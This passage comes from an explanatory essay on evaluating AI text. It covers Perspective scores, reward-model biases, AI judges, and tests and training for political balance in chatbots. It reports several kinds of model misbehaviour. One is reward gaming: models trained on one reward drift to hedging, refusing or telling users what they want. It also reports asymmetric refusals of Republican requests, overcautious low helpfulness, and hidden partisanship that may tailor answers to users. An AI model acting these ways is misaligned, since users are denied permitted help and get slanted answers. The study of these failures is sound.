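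Even the meaning of the number is unclear. A score of 0.7 looks like a 70% chance that a text is toxic, but Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 in such a dataset really are toxic. If only 5% of a developer's collection is toxic, and the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise similar to those in the dataset, the odds for a text with that score become

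(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

In this collection, a document scoring exactly 0.7 has about an 11% probability of being toxic, so a filter would discard eight harmless documents with that score for each toxic one. The developer can correct for this by labelling a sample of the collection being filtered, but would have to repeat the check whenever the classifier changed, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update.

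### Nuance and reasoning in chatbot answers

Perspective's nuance score is also hard to distinguish from its reasoning score. The clearest evidence comes from a study by Kyrychenko and colleagues of which qualities people prefer in chatbot answers. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,394 people from 74 countries talked to 21 language models. Participants chose to discuss anything they liked, something related to their values, or a controversial topic. They saw two to four answers to their opening message and rated each on a 100-point slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers ran Perspective on the opening messages and answers from 7,960 English conversations, then estimated how each score related to the ratings while holding the other scores constant.

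The nuance and reasoning scores correlated at about 0.9, which means that either one predicts about 81% of the variation in the other. When two predictors are this similar, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects, so Kyrychenko and colleagues multiplied them into a single variable. They fitted one model for whether an answer got the highest rating and another for the logarithm of the rating itself:

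| Perspective score of the answer | Coefficient for getting the highest rating | Coefficient for the log rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning × nuance | 1.036 | 1.217 |
| Toxicity | 0.729 | −0.659 |
| Curiosity | 0.324 | −0.159 |
| Affinity (shared interests or outlook) | 0.129 (unclear) | −0.023 (unclear) |
| Respect | −0.095 (unclear) | −0.057 (unclear) |
| Compassion | −0.097 (unclear) | 0.176 |
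| Personal story | −0.441 | −0.650 |

"Unclear" marks results that did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for evidence. The combined score was the strongest predictor in both models, and its coefficient for the highest rating was 0.766 in conversations on any subject and 1.453 in controversial ones.

The published percentages overstate this effect. The paper gives an 18.18% increase in the odds of the highest rating for each 10% increase in reasoning and nuance. Raising the combined score all the way from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by e^1.036, or 2.82, which is an increase of 182%, and the paper takes a tenth of that. But the odds compound, like interest, so a step of 0.1 multiplies them by

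e^(0.1 × 1.036) ≈ 1.109

The correct increase is therefore about 11%. For controversial conversations, the same correction reduces the figure from 32.76% to about 16%. A step of 0.1 in the combined score is also fairly large. For example, an answer that scored 0.5 on both qualities would have to score 0.59 on both to gain that 0.1.

The correlation of 0.9 between reasoning and nuance scores is evidence of poor discriminant validity, meaning that the scores don't separate the two qualities well, but it has several possible causes. Jigsaw's two definitions overlap, and chatbots may really argue better when they cover more points of view. The classifier could also be responding to something both qualities share, such as length or a formal style. The regressions did not control for length, so people's preference for "nuance" may partly be a preference for longer answers. Researchers could test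 whether the classifier can tell the two qualities apart by writing answers that have only one of them. A tightly argued case for one side should score high on reasoning and low on nuance, and a vague survey of opinions should do the reverse.

Perspective was also trained on online comments, but Kyrychenko and colleagues applied it to chatbot answers, where the same phrases can mean something different. "Would you like more detail?" may show curiosity in a comment, but a chatbot may add it to every answer. Toxic messages from users predicted higher compassion scores for the answers (0.288), perhaps because chatbots often reply to abuse with a stock expression of concern. In controversial conversations, answers with higher respect scores got lower ratings (−0.363). Jigsaw's definition of respect includes deference and appreciation, so the classifier may have given flattering answers high scores.

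Answers with higher toxicity scores tended to get lower ratings overall but had better odds of getting the highest rating, an effect that was clear only in controversial conversations. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that reducing ratings to a single preferred answer loses important detail. The classifier may also have given higher toxicity scores to answers that named the groups in a dispute, and some users may have preferred those answers to evasive ones. Human labels on the answers would help decide between these explanations, but the study used only Perspective's scores.

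### What reward models prefer

Developers train reward models on preferences like those in PRISM. To find out what such models had learned, Christian and colleagues had ten open-source reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that the model treats as a unit, and each model had a vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

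Words with positive sentiment got higher rewards, which is appropriate for the question. But in eight of the ten models, rewards also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so these models distinguished more finely between "good" and "wonderful" than between "bad" and "horrific". When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words got higher rewards and the asymmetry reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal clearly. So the models were most sensitive to differences among words that fit the question, and did not simply reward positive sentiment. Christian and colleagues worry about this because developers nearly always ask raters which answer is better, and a reward model trained that way may be poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one.

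Some tokens, including "depends" and refusals such as "impossible", got high rewards as answers to questions about both the best and the worst thing ever. A model trained on a nuance score could likewise learn that a noncommittal answer is fairly safe whatever the question. One-word answers are an artificial test, though, and a full answer that said only "it depends" might do badly.

The reward models also scored common words higher. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, this was still true of five of the ten models when the prompt asked for the greatest thing and eight when it asked for the worst. References to some minorities got very low scores. One model ranked "homosexuals" second from the bottom of its vocabulary, among fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of safety training data. If so, this is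 the same kind of error that Perspective made with "I am a gay man".

The reward models also differed from one another. Two from the same developer ranked different words highest, "love" and "wonder" in one and "freedom" and "opportunity" in the other. Part of the difference came from the language model each was built on. A developer who swaps one reward model for another with a similar benchmark score may therefore change which values are rewarded.

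### How AI judges blur separate criteria

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites evidence that AI judges given a rubric often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the rubric's definition, and that they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Mixing up criteria in this way resembles the halo effect in human raters.

Halo effects are hard to measure because good essays tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 AI judges that scored essays on separate traits. The judges' raw scores for different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but most of that probably reflected real differences between writers. The researchers therefore used a measurement model to remove the correlation that the essays' overall quality could explain. The remaining correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from about 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

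AI judges do seem to have a halo effect, but the data don't show that it is larger than the one in human raters. When the researchers fitted the measurement model to human scores alone, the remaining correlations for the human raters were between 0.00 and 0.26. When they fitted it to human and AI scores together, the correlations for the same human raters rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. The researchers conclude that comparisons between studies with different calibrations can't be interpreted, including the one they had planned in advance.

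*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* follows earlier advice to reduce the halo effect by asking the judge about one criterion at a time. The judge then doesn't see its score for reasoning when it scores nuance. This doesn't help if the judge uses the same cue, such as formal prose, to score both, because the cue is still in the text.

The opposite failure is to miss a change that matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges with two kinds of edit. Some edits altered a text without affecting the construct, so the verdict should have stayed the same, while others changed the construct slightly, so the verdict should have changed too. On scales from 0 to 1, the judges scored 0.945 for stability under irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. The "however" counter would score even higher on stability, as long as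 the edits didn't add or remove the words it counts.

Chen and colleagues studied overclaiming, in which a claim covers too many cases or is too definite about each one. For example, if a text says that a policy "may reduce crime in some cities", changing "some cities" to "cities" widens the claim, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes it firmer. Judges detected wider claims more often and largely missed firmer ones. A judge with this weakness would measure nuance poorly, because an answer could drop its justified "may" and "probably" without losing much of its score.

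AI judges also have trouble following a rubric's scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested whether judges still followed a rubric's meaning when the direction of its scale changed, or relied on prior associations with the numbers. On a set of summaries, six of the seven judges did worst on coherence or relevance and best on consistency. The exception, GPT-5.4, did worst on consistency. The study did not test nuance or balance, which are probably more like coherence than consistency because they too depend on how the parts of a text fit together.

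### Testing whether a judge uses the right components

An AI judge may reach the right label through a shortcut. Pita collects cases in which the shortcut became visible, several of them from research on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into types such as care and authority. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as about authority. In another study, GPT-4 saw all the foundations at once, and only 13% to 19% of its authority labels were right. In a third, a model applied the label 96% more often than humans did, but 38% less often on the same texts after researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

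The best human coder reached an F1 of 0.67 on authority, compared with 0.25 for the best model, so the label can be applied with some success. Labels for care, which is easier to recognise, stayed stable when the prompt was changed in the same ways. Following the advice to ask about one criterion at a time may reduce the halo effect, but these results suggest that it may also change what the judge counts as an instance of that criterion.

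Errors can also produce false findings. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the models' errors varied with who was speaking. On the code for low educational ambition, the errors differed enough between parents of sons and parents of daughters to create a pattern that wasn't in the interviews. A classifier trained on the human labels made biased errors on only one code, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the language models' bias.

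Pita's proposed remedy, "grain calibration", makes the judge show its working:

1. Researchers split the construct into the components that its theory requires.
2. They turn each component into yes-or-no questions that the model can answer reliably, and have it quote the words that support each answer.
3. They combine the answers with an explicit rule, usually a regression fitted to human labels, which gives each question a visible weight.
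4. They compare the weights with the theory and revise the questions where the two disagree.

For nuance, the questions might be whether a text mentions a second point of view (a), whether it treats that view as having some merit (b), and whether it adds useful context (c), each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the fitted rule is

log-odds of "nuanced" = −3 + 4a + 0.1b + 0.5c

A text that mentions its opponents only to mock them has a log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of getting the label. Treating them fairly raises this to only 75%. The rule might agree quite well with the human labels, but the tiny weight on fair treatment (b) means that either the model judges fairness badly or the raters paid little attention to it when they labelled the texts.

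Researchers can also compare the rule with an ordinary judge that gives its verdict in one step. If the ordinary judge matches the human labels much better, it is probably using something the questions leave out. That could be a component of nuance or a shortcut the raters share, and the gap alone doesn't show which.

Pita's paper presents no data, and no one has yet given a full demonstration. The most direct support comes from the speed-dating study, in which breaking the task into parts afterwards roughly doubled the variation that the model's predictions explained. That is encouraging, but a model can predict better without using the right components. The quotations are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model can find supporting words after settling on an answer for other reasons. Editing the quoted words and asking again, as Chen and colleagues do with whole verdicts, would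 test whether the answer depends on those words.

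## Balance: rival definitions, tests and a training run

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, and it writes a good one without any counterarguments. If balance means equal treatment, the essay passes as long as the chatbot would write an equally good one for the other side. If a balanced answer has to mention opposing views, or fall halfway between what left-wing and right-wing writers would say, the essay fails. It probably also fails if balance means that equal shares of each side find their views fairly represented, since opponents won't find theirs in it.

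Developers already use some of these definitions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, scores its models on both equal treatment and mention of opposing views. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, have trained a model towards the midpoint between partisan texts. A model can therefore become more balanced by one definition and less balanced by another.

### Four definitions of balance

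Equal treatment is easiest to defend when users want help with their own arguments. A tester can check whether campaign volunteers from both parties get equally good help without deciding which party is right about tax. But the paired requests must differ only in political side. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, pair gun control with Second Amendment rights, which seems fair, but also empathy with logic and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. They also pair politicians. If one politician has broken more promises than the other, an accurate account of her faults will be longer, and a test of equal treatment may count the difference as bias. The test would also pass a model that misled both sides equally.

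Defining balance as the mention of opposing views suits people who see only one answer, as nearly all users do. A tester can also check for it in a single text, without inventing a mirror image. But a token sentence may be enough to pass. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) looks for "however" and "although" statements as well as straightforward accounts of the other side, so its test partly resembles the "however" counter. Such words can also tilt a text. Phan and colleagues list "undercutting by conjunction" as a technique of bias, as when a sentence grants that a policy improved some things and then undercuts that concession after a "but". And somebody who asked for a persuasive essay may not want it to include the other side's case.

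A midpoint between partisan texts works for open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", which take no side and have no obvious mirror image. A trainer can also use it to judge whether an answer is too far left or too far right. The usual objection is that the middle is a political position too. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* makes this point about moderate opinions. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor asks whether a model in the exact centre would be neutral or biased towards "neoliberal centrism". The midpoint also moves whenever one side does. If one party doubled the tariffs it wanted, a model trained to the midpoint would move part of the way with it, even if the evidence about tariffs hadn't changed.

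*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) would let the people whose views are at stake judge whether an answer is neutral. Surveyors ask people on each side whether the answer fairly includes their perspective, accepting that it may include others too. The best answer has "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side approve of it, and the same percentage of both. Stray compares this to a numerical version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

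The two requirements can conflict. Suppose surveys about a gun law give these results:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 74% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 35% |

B wins under strict equality, although both sides like A better. But Stray also describes the winner as the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which would be A, since at least 74% of each side approve of it. That definition seems more sensible, but a developer would have to choose one before using approval as a reward. Surveys are also expensive, and somebody has to decide what the sides are. That is fairly easy for abortion in the United States and much harder for a dispute over housing that splits both parties.

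Stray also rejects defining a neutral chatbot as one that never changes anybody's vote. He describes an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which discussing politics with language models made people of all political orientations up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A developer could train that effect away, but the resulting model would hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Stray therefore thinks a shift towards Biden is not enough to show bias, because it matters whether the models persuaded people with better arguments or by leaving things out.

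### When the evidence is lopsided

False balance means giving a fringe claim the same weight as a well-supported one, and all four definitions can produce it. If the claim is that vaccines cause autism, equal treatment would require equally strong essays for and against it. A score for mentioning opposing views would rise if an accurate answer added a paragraph supporting the claim. A midpoint between an accurate text and an anti-vaccine text is partly wrong.

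Maximum equal approval does better in one respect, because an answer can describe vaccine sceptics' beliefs in terms they would accept and then explain why the evidence is against them. But some sceptics will not approve of any answer that contradicts their beliefs. If 90% of other people and 20% of sceptics approve of the accurate answer, while 55% of each group approve of a vaguer one, the vaguer answer wins under either reading of Stray's rule. Stray accepts that the process will not always give an ideal result, and treats it as a default when nobody has more specific knowledge.

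Anthropic handles the problem with exceptions. It says Claude should make the best case for "most" viewpoints, and should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are open before a balance score means anything, and the score doesn't show whether that decision was right. Many disputes also mix facts and values. Economists can study how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but their data won't settle how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay. A rubric could require an answer to follow the evidence on job losses and to treat both sides equally on whether the trade-off is fair.

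Phan and colleagues also describe "weaponized nuance", which means calling inconvenient conclusions complicated while stating convenient ones flatly. A tester can detect this only by comparing several answers. A nuance classifier that reads one text at a time would probably give the evasive answer a high score.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic published its automated test in November 2025, when, as Fortune (2025) reports, the White House's AI adviser was accusing the company of pushing liberal ideology. The test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. It uses 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about research. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scores the answers on three criteria:

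- Even-handedness is whether both answers help to a similar depth, with similar engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side through counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty.
- Refusals is whether the model declines the request.

Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main result and tested six models:

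| Model | Even-handedness | Answers with opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below the four models with figures here |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below the four models with figures here |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Gemini ranks first for treating the sides alike and Llama ranks last, but Llama mentioned opposing views more often than Gemini. A developer's choice of model could therefore depend on which score they used. Refusals were fairly rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9%.

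The comparison between companies is rough because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says such prompts can appreciably change the result. It also lists other limits, including the focus on American politics and on single answers to short prompts.

Anthropic acknowledges that it chose how strict to make the test, and it aimed for a middle ground. Models would rarely pass if both answers had to place "although" within their first ten words, but a test that only required answers of similar length would miss loaded wording. A score of 95% therefore depends on how strict Anthropic made the test as well as on how Claude behaves.

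### How much the graders agree

Anthropic checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 about whether a pair of answers was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the AI graders were substantially more consistent than people.

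These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail another 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Kappa, which corrects for this, comes out as follows if 90% of pairs pass in each comparison:

| Graders | Raw agreement | Kappa |
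|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% | 0.56 |
| Two people | 85% | 0.17 |

The people did a different exercise from the AI graders and may have passed fewer pairs, which could explain why the human figure looks very poor. If they passed 70%, chance agreement would be 58% and their kappa would be 0.64, about the same as for the AI graders. Without the pass rates, we can't tell whether people or models are more consistent.

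Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. Llama 4 scored far below the rest, and with so few models, one outlier like that can produce much of the correlation.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 and Claude differed most when grading Llama 4. In some of the pairs that GPT-5 passed and Claude failed, one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. The two graders seem to have weighed parts of the instructions differently, and Claude's reading is closer to Anthropic's written definition. A developer who used GPT-5's verdicts as a reward could teach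 a model that a noncommittal answer to one side is good enough.

### Character training and the 99% score

Anthropic trains its models for balance as well as testing them for it. In what it calls character training, it writes traits in the first person and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match them. The traits include answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, explaining different perspectives with nuance, and respecting traditional values alongside more progressive ones. Anthropic has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, and its system prompt for Claude also includes explicit instructions on neutrality.

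The traits don't closely match the main test, which measures equal treatment. Giving an answer that nobody could identify as left or right is close to the midpoint definition, and explaining several perspectives is close to mentioning opposing views. This mismatch is a mild advantage. When a test differs from the reward, the model has had less chance to learn the test's quirks, so the result is better evidence.

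Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, before the American midterm elections, the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A score that high leaves little room to compare the three models or detect later improvement.

*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit by the largely automated website The Stochastic Parrot, found that the Anthropic pages it checked don't give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the 99% score. The site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 mirrored pairs of its own, using judges from other companies, and each model passed between 34 and 36. The margins of error run from 82% to 100%, so the result is consistent with a score of 99% or 90%.

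The Stochastic Parrot tested Republican and Democratic versions of one request, for an email involving a neighbour, ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If those are its true refusal rates, a test that ran each version only once would miss the bias about one time in three, because the model would help both sides 27% of the time and refuse both 7% of the time.

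The test may not cover what people usually ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of conversations touched on politics on Election Day. Most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But people asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding. A test built largely on requests to argue, persuade or evaluate is weaker evidence of whether Claude would describe two unknown candidates for county judge equally well.

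### OpenAI's measure

OpenAI published a different measure in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It is meant to test realistic conversations, mainly in American English, and uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes five versions of each topic, worded from emotionally charged conservative through neutral to emotionally charged liberal. One of the charged liberal questions refers to "racist border militarization".

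The test scores each answer separately on five axes of bias. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 generally stayed neutral on balanced or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias mainly on emotionally charged ones. When it showed bias, it tended to offer personal opinions, frame the issue from one side or amplify the user's rhetoric.

Scoring answers one at a time can catch a model that repeats every user's slogans back to them. Paired Prompts could miss this, since such a model treats both sides alike. But scoring single answers can't reveal whether the model gives one side better answers than the other.

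OpenAI found that strongly liberal prompts triggered more bias than strongly conservative ones. This could be a fault in the model, but the liberal prompts may also have been more provocative. OpenAI doesn't say exactly who wrote them, and it would need evidence that the two sets were equally provocative before attributing the whole difference to the model.

The company also estimated that signs of political bias appear in less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If ChatGPT's users brought up politics as often as Claude's did in Anthropic's one-week sample, 0.01% of all answers would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low but 17 times the published figure.

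### Training a model on balance

Phan and colleagues turned balance into a reward in May 2026 to target what they call covert bias, which readers can see only by comparing answers. In their main example, GPT-5.5 stated no political opinion in either of two answers. It declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a careful critique of particular laws and movements, but it wrote ten headed sections of criticism when the target was Christianity.

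Their test pairs 50 left-coded subjects with 50 right-coded ones. It asks the model to say how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five different wordings, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. Two AI judges then produce two scores:

- For sentiment consistency, a judge reads both answers in a pair and looks for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words, selective sourcing and false balance. It marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
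- For helpfulness consistency, a judge reads each answer by itself and marks it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

The second score's name is misleading, because the score averages the helpfulness of all the answers without comparing the two sides. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped everyone. Only a very high score guarantees much consistency. At 95%, for example, the average gap between the sides can't be more than 10 percentage points.

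Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. They took subjects from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept roughly 500 that clearly divide left and right in American or Western politics. Half the prompts asked the model how good or bad a position, policy or person was. For these, a judge scored helpfulness from 0 to 5, and the reward ran from −4 for the lowest score to 2 for the highest.

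The other half were open requests of the form "Tell me about" a subject. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written two anchor texts that appeared neutral, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed the model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the midpoint between the anchors. It also scored helpfulness from 0 to 2. The training procedure converted both scores into points and multiplied them. The table shows the result, and what adding the points would have given:

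| Answer | Balance points | Helpfulness points | Product (reward) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the scores were added, a slightly slanted answer with real content would score no higher than an empty, evasive one, and gibberish with no political slant would score as high as a detailed partisan answer. Multiplying them gives gibberish zero and ranks the slightly slanted answer above the evasive one. The points still reflect a political judgement that a slightly slanted but informative answer is worth one and a half times as much as a balanced but evasive one.

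Phan and colleagues needed both kinds of reward because a model can game either one alone. A model trained only on the balance reward drifts towards hedging, refusing and presenting both sides whatever the request, while one trained only on the helpfulness reward uncritically says whatever the user wants to hear. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, illustrates the first failure. It scored 48.6% for sentiment consistency, higher than every newer commercial model in the study, but only 24.4% for helpfulness.

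The training raised both scores by a wide margin. The last column of this table gives results on Anthropic's public set of paired requests, which Phan and colleagues had kept out of the training:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
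| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

There are good reasons to think the improvement is real. GPT-5.5 judged the final answers but was not the judge used in training, so the gain doesn't just reflect the model learning to match its training judge's preferences. When three other models repeated the judging, sentiment consistency rose by about 25 to 39 percentage points, compared with 41 under GPT-5.5. The training also helped on a quite different test, which infers from forced choices how much a model values the lives of different groups. Before training, Qwen's valuations of other racial groups differed from its valuation of white people by a factor of about 38 on average. Training reduced that factor to about 3, which is still alarmingly high.

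Prompting didn't achieve the same thing. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

The anchors are the weakest part of the method, because they define the midpoint. If the left-wing anchor is subtle and the right-wing one heavy-handed, the point halfway between them is to the right of where it should be, and the model learns to treat it as balanced. To check for some problems of this kind, Phan and colleagues had an AI judge examine anchor pairs from four models. It found 97.6% of Gemini's pairs different enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 also sometimes refused to slant a text to the right, or slanted it to the left instead.

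But that audit tests only whether the two anchors differ and lean in the intended directions, not whether they lean equally far. The researchers say they haven't tested anchors that people wrote and labelled, and they name this as a possible improvement. People's own politics would affect their writing and labels, but conservatives could at least say whether the right-wing anchor sounds like a conservative or like a language model's imitation of one.

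The trained model is also still left of the political centre. On a scale built from choices between American policies, where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump 9.7, it moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Phan and colleagues targeted hidden slant, not the model's policy preferences, and they note that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group who deliberate and then recommend policy.

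### One model, several verdicts

GPT-5.5 treats both sides fairly 90% of the time by Anthropic's criterion but scores 38% for sentiment consistency. The Washington Post's test in June 2026 found mostly left-leaning arguments. If all three measure political balance, their results should agree.

Part of the gap comes from how strict the tests are. Anthropic's test mainly checks whether both sides get comparable help, and its designers avoided setting an impossibly high bar. Phan and colleagues' judge looks for any of 38 techniques, and if its three grades count as 100%, 50% and 0%, a model with a slight bias in every pair scores 50%. GPT-5.5 could easily write equally long and detailed answers for both sides but use warmer words for one. The Post's finding also gives the direction of the bias, which neither percentage shows.

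The tests agree better on which models are more balanced than on how balanced they are. Across the five commercial models in the table above, Anthropic's even-handedness score correlates at about 0.97 with sentiment consistency and almost exactly zero with helpfulness. This is a little surprising, because Phan and colleagues describe Anthropic's test as similar to their helpfulness score. Five models are far too few to settle anything, and Grok 4.3's low scores account for much of the 0.97 correlation. Still, the pattern fits the earlier point that the helpfulness score doesn't measure consistency.

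Rankings also depend on the judge. Phan and colleagues' own model comes first under all four judges, but the order of the other models changes, contrary to the paper's claim that the ranking holds. When GPT-5.5 judges itself and the other models, it gets the headline score of 38.0% for sentiment consistency and ranks third of six commercial models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge, GPT-5.5 scores 26.8% and comes last. A model may give higher scores to text in its own style, or the two judges may apply different standards for bias.

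Even the same questions can give different results. Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, while Phan and colleagues got 90% with Anthropic's public prompts, which is twice the failure rate. The difference may be due to their testing the model without the instructions that Anthropic adds on its website. People who use Claude through another company's product may not get those instructions either.

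### Neutral answers from a partisan model

Many earlier studies found that language models lean left, usually by asking them to agree or disagree with political statements. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that this format may create some of the lean these studies found, because a model that has to choose can't say that there are arguments on both sides. She instead had two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, complete 84 sentences with openings such as "Medicare for All would". One was the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the other was the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions and match human preferences.

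The base model took sides, though not always the same one. It called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and abortion access a right. The trained version gave balanced answers to every political prompt. It described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access. The training worked by most of the definitions above.

Tam then compared the two models' internal activity. She had earlier used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the trained version's activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. On the new prompts, the base model's activity along this direction ranged from −0.5 to 1.25, while the trained version's ranged from about 0 to 0.39. Five internal features that respond to partisan talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were sometimes active in the base model but never in the trained one.

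She also artificially raised or lowered two of these five features while the models wrote, along with three others that reflect style rather than policy. Raising the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the trained version still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text. "Cut" may be too strong, because in her earlier work, pushing the trained version hard along the whole partisan direction did change its stance. The comparison between the models is also imperfect, because she had found the direction in the trained version and the base model may organise politics differently. The results come from one small 2024 model, trained without reinforcement learning.

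Her study also includes a score that measures the wrong thing. The trained model's internal positions averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were neutral. Most of that number was a constant that came from the congressional tweets. The single feature that contributed most responds to formal writing with numbered points and citations, which was more common in Republican tweets. A monitor that used this internal score to measure political leaning would have counted that writing style as conservatism.

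If Tam is right, the neutrality that balance tests measure may hold only while the conversation has revealed little about the user. A long conversation can reveal that someone is a Republican or a Democrat, and the model can then begin to give that person the answers they want. The tests by Anthropic and by Phan and colleagues would miss this because both use single, short exchanges. A tester could check for it by ending two conversations with the same neutral question, after the user has mentioned volunteering for Democrats in one and for Republicans in the other.

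## What happens to models filtered or rewarded by these scores

Phan and colleagues rewarded a small model for balance, and it became more even-handed, as they intended. Training on a score can also have unintended effects, even when the model never games the score. A toxicity filter removes harmless writing along with abuse, and rewarding one quality can make another worse.

### Whose writing a toxicity filter removes

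Some of the most detailed measurements of filtering date from 2021. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a language model on C4, a large public collection of web pages. They then trained new copies on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a set threshold on Perspective's toxicity scale. Each model continued the same prompts 25 times, and the researchers counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5:

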